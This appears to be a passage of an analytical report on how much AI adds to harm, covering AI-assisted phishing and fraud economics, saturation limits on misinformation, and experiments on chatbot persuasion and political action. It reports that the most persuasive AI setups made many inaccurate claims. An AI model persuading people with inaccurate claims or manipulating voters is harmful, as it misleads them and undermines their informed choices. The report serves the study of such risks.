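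Interviewers could ask more directly which victims a worker would have contacted without AI, but low-level workers may not know what their bosses would have done. Conversations among offenders are another source of evidence. Euronews' *Cybercriminals gave AI a go and came away disappointed, study finds* (2026) describes research on discussions among cybercriminals, many of whom called AI tools "not particularly useful". The researchers found no significant evidence that AI had made them better at hacking. But criminals who have found a profitable use for AI may keep it to themselves.

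A second approach is to compare earnings, since criminals are unlikely to do by hand what would lose them money. Using the average Russian wage and a mid-range guess at how many clicks lead to a payment, Heiding and colleagues (2024) estimate that expert-written phishing earns $2 an hour less than an ordinary job, while fully automated phishing earns $95 an hour more. If so, few people would have done this work without AI. But the guess is based on legitimate marketing, and at the study's highest rate, expert-written phishing earns $6 an hour more than an ordinary job. Whether most of the AI phishing is additional or a possible substitute for phishing by hand therefore depends on one unknown number.

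Costs also show where AI hasn't yet replaced people. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to AI models. As the price of that access falls, researchers could track whether gangs keep the same number of conversations going with fewer workers, which would be substitution, or start many more conversations.

The third approach is to look at times when AI is suddenly unavailable. Suppose a gang normally sends 1,000 AI-written messages an hour, and during a two-hour outage it sends 700 an hour by hand. That suggests it would send 70 percent of its messages without AI. But if it sends 1,300 an hour for the next two hours, it has only postponed the rest. A longer interruption would be more informative, but would also give the gang time to hire people or find another model.

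Bans in particular countries are less useful than outages, because offenders get around them. Of the 34 insiders, 30 reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides a user's location. An outage affects everyone who relies on the service, wherever they are. Email companies could compare the volume of malicious email during an outage with the volume in the hours before and after, and use software like Barracuda's to see how much of it AI had written. If the AI-written share fell while the total stayed the same, the senders had another method ready.

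## When more AI output adds little harm

Harm doesn't always rise in proportion to the number of attempts. A gang that uses AI to send twice as many fraudulent messages may steal twice as much, or it may steal hardly any more. Saturation is the point at which more or better AI output adds little further harm because something else limits the harm.

As the number of attempts grows, harm can rise steeply at first, while each extra attempt reaches someone new, and then level off. The harm from a false story may be limited by how much people read or how many of them a platform shows it to, and the harm from fraud by criminals' ability to move stolen money.

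### A gang with too few bank accounts

Suppose a gang tricks 40 people a day into sending $2,000 each. It collects the money through bank accounts opened under false names, which can take 50 payments a day before the banks get suspicious. With AI, the gang makes twice as many calls and tricks 80 people a day, but the accounts can still take only 50 payments. Losses rise by 25 percent, and doubling the calls again would not raise them further.

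| | People tricked | Payments the accounts can take | Losses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 50 | $80,000 |
| AI makes extra calls | 80 | 50 | $100,000 |
| AI helps open accounts | 40 | 75 | $80,000 |
| AI does both | 80 | 75 | $150,000 |

AI can also raise the limit, here by forging the documents the gang needs to open more accounts. Forged documents alone add nothing, because the gang already had more accounts than it used. But AI that both makes calls and forges documents adds $70,000 a day, compared with $20,000 for the extra calls alone. An analyst who studied only the calls might conclude that this kind of fraud was saturated, which would be true only until accounts became easier to open.

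If an older model already fills the gang's 50 daily payment slots, a better model has zero marginal risk against that baseline, although AI as a whole has added $20,000 a day.

### Does demand limit misinformation?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argue that there is already so much misinformation that more would add little harm. A larger supply would increase its spread only if false stories were scarce or if many people wanted some that they couldn't find, and neither seems to be true. False stories are cheap to make and free to read, and most go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small group of very active people, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, seek it out. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that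 their popularity depends on demand.

They also argue that attention is finite, so AI can't increase the number of stories people notice. This limit means that each additional post about a story reaches fewer new people. Suppose 10,000 people would believe a certain false story, and each post about it reaches a random fifth of them. One post reaches 2,000 people and two reach 3,600, an increase of 80 percent. Eight posts reach about 8,300 and sixteen reach about 9,700, an increase of only 17 percent. With real audiences, the gains probably shrink sooner because the same active users see most of the posts.

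Better fakes face a similar limit, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and wouldn't see them. Simon and colleagues calculate that misinformation would gain more from AI than reliable news would only if AI raised misinformation's appeal 20 to 100 times as much. Makers of false stories also often don't use the better tools they already have, such as photo editors, because a crude fake is good enough for an audience that likes the message.

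Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, updated the argument after the 2024 elections and described attention as "the main bottleneck". They cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. This is strong evidence that more adverts add little during an election, when voters are already overwhelmed with messages. It is weaker evidence about places where people receive few messages, and Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence there. Most of their evidence also comes from rich democracies with many competing news outlets.

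Some propagandists can't produce as much content as they want. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, agree that changing public opinion at scale will remain difficult, but expect AI to matter most for groups with few resources and for governments that control how AI is developed. A small group that couldn't afford writers in five languages can now publish in all five. The Russian-run site DC Weekly may also have been short of content, since its output more than doubled after it switched to AI.

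AI content can also win attention. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026) describes a flood of synthetic content, much of it designed to grab attention or rank high in search results. According to PBS's *AI content supercharges confusion and spreads misleading information, critics warn*, AI-made videos of diving cats and of rabbits on a trampoline have each had hundreds of millions of views. But these videos don't spread political lies, and the time people spend watching them might even leave less attention for propaganda.

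### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The argument about attention applies most clearly to posts and articles. Critics can reply that AI may also choose different arguments for each person or answer objections in conversation, and researchers have tested both.

In 2024 Josh Goldstein and colleagues published a study of 8,221 Americans. Some read articles from real covert propaganda campaigns, and others read versions written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. About 24 percent of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. AI could therefore save a propagandist work without making the articles more convincing.

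*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversation on a much larger scale. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, typically for about nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The design separates the effects of several things that might make AI more persuasive.

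| Change | Added shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, with open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, with leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
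| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Making models larger yields diminishing gains in persuasiveness. Each additional 1.6 points requires ten times as much computing power, so doubling the power would add only about half a point to an average effect of roughly 9 points. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

Training for persuasion was more efficient. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the separate model chose which one to send. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An actor with little computing power could therefore match the persuasiveness of a recently leading model,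 and a rule that covered only the largest models would not apply to the small model used. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasion.

Personal targeting added little, at most 1 point with any method. But the models had only a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and up to nine other facts, such as age and party. A chatbot with access to years of someone's private conversations might gain more from targeting.

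The number of factual claims mattered most. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, although more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate.

In a successor study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against people. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people who didn't know whether their partner was human. AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. The debaters had prepared for hours and could win £1,000.

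The researchers then made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell from about 14 points to 10, matching that of debaters who had received extra coaching. Tripling the claims thus raised persuasion by only about 40 percent, so more information still helps at this level, but with diminishing returns.

### Finding people who will talk

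The researchers paid their participants to talk, and a propagandist might have to do the same. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried recruiting people with adverts on Meta's platforms. One advert offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, only 73 sent two or more messages. If half of American adults saw the advert and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would talk to the chatbot and about 57,000 would change their minds.

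In survey experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. Including the cost of recruitment, they estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. This apparent advantage depends on assuming that chatbots would keep their full survey effect in real life while videos would keep only 1 percent, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14 percent, videos would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

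The chatbots in that study are now old. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer ones in two experiments with 19,145 people. On immigration, conversations with AI raised support for a policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Simon and Altay cited the earlier tie as a reason not to worry, so that part of their argument is out of date. Their point about reaching people still applies, because the newer study also paid people to take part.

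*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) explains why reach usually matters more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. For example, a chatbot that persuades 10 percent of 1,000 people changes 100 minds, while a video that persuades 1 percent of a million people changes 10,000.

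The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the 2026 opinion experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A campaign that wanted to change votes would therefore need to reach people close to the election or keep talking with them. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or saturate too.

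The number of willing listeners may be growing anyway. Simon and Altay cited a survey in which only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news, but Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, reports that millions of people now use chatbots to find or create election information. This relaxes the limit on attention mainly for the companies that run popular chatbots and anyone who gains influence over what those chatbots say, because they can reach these people without buying adverts. An outside propagandist with a new chatbot still has to find an audience.

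### What the election counts measure

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation, collected 215 incidents of generative AI use for *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). The incidents cover all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, an average of about four per country. In its press release, IPIE called the use of AI widespread, while CIVICUS referred to "just 215 instances" of deepfake disinformation in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*.

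The number supports neither description very well. IPIE built its list from media reports, which miss whatever journalists don't notice. The list also includes uses such as voter targeting, which need not deceive anyone. A count of incidents doesn't measure how many people saw each one or changed their vote because of it. Many of the fakes would also have been cheap to make without AI.

Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections in 2024. If this AI-involved share is accurate, AI can't have added much to the number of false posts that fact-checkers caught there during those elections. But fact-checkers choose what to examine, may not recognise text written by AI, and can't rate private conversations with chatbots.

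These figures cover one year, and the technology has changed a great deal since. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warn against mistaking the lack of a catastrophe in 2024 for stability. Later figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, found that in the 2025 German elections about 7 percent of posts from the far-right AfD party's Facebook and Instagram accounts contained AI-generated content. That was the highest share of any party, but it covers all of one party's posts, whether true or false, so it doesn't show that AI misinformation had grown sevenfold since Meta's report.

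Nobody seems to have repeated IPIE's worldwide count for 2025 or 2026, and a new count might miss the most important change. In a 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A database of deepfakes in the news would include few of these conversations.

### When success is already close to 100 percent

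Experiments can have a ceiling effect. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the largest possible risk ratio is 1 divided by the success rate without AI.

| Success without AI | Largest possible risk ratio | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 95 points |
| 50% | 2 | 50 points |
| 80% | 1.25 | 20 points |
| 95% | 1.05 | 5 points |

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 78 percent of the control arm learned to measure small volumes of liquid. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.29 times the control arm's. The observed ratio of 1.05 is therefore weak evidence about how much AI would help with a harder task.

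When a measured outcome is the harm itself and is already near its ceiling, AI can add little to it. If a scam already works on 95 percent of the people who answer the phone, a more convincing voice can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points, though AI could still add victims by making more calls. A ceiling is misleading when the outcome is a proxy for something more difficult.

When each step in a risk chain is already likely to succeed, AI can raise its probability only by a small ratio, but these ratios multiply across the chain. If AI raises the chance of passing each of five independent steps from 90 to 99 percent, the chance of passing all five rises from 59 to 95 percent.

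Opinion scales have ceilings too. In the 2026 contest between AI and people, AI led by 8.7 points among participants who began with fairly low agreement and by 3.7 points among those who began with fairly high agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale.

But people who already agree may not have acted on their opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI tried to get participants to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but it increased signing mostly among existing supporters. The models and strategies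 that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A researcher who measured only the opinions of existing supporters could conclude that AI had almost nothing left to add, and miss its effect on their actions.
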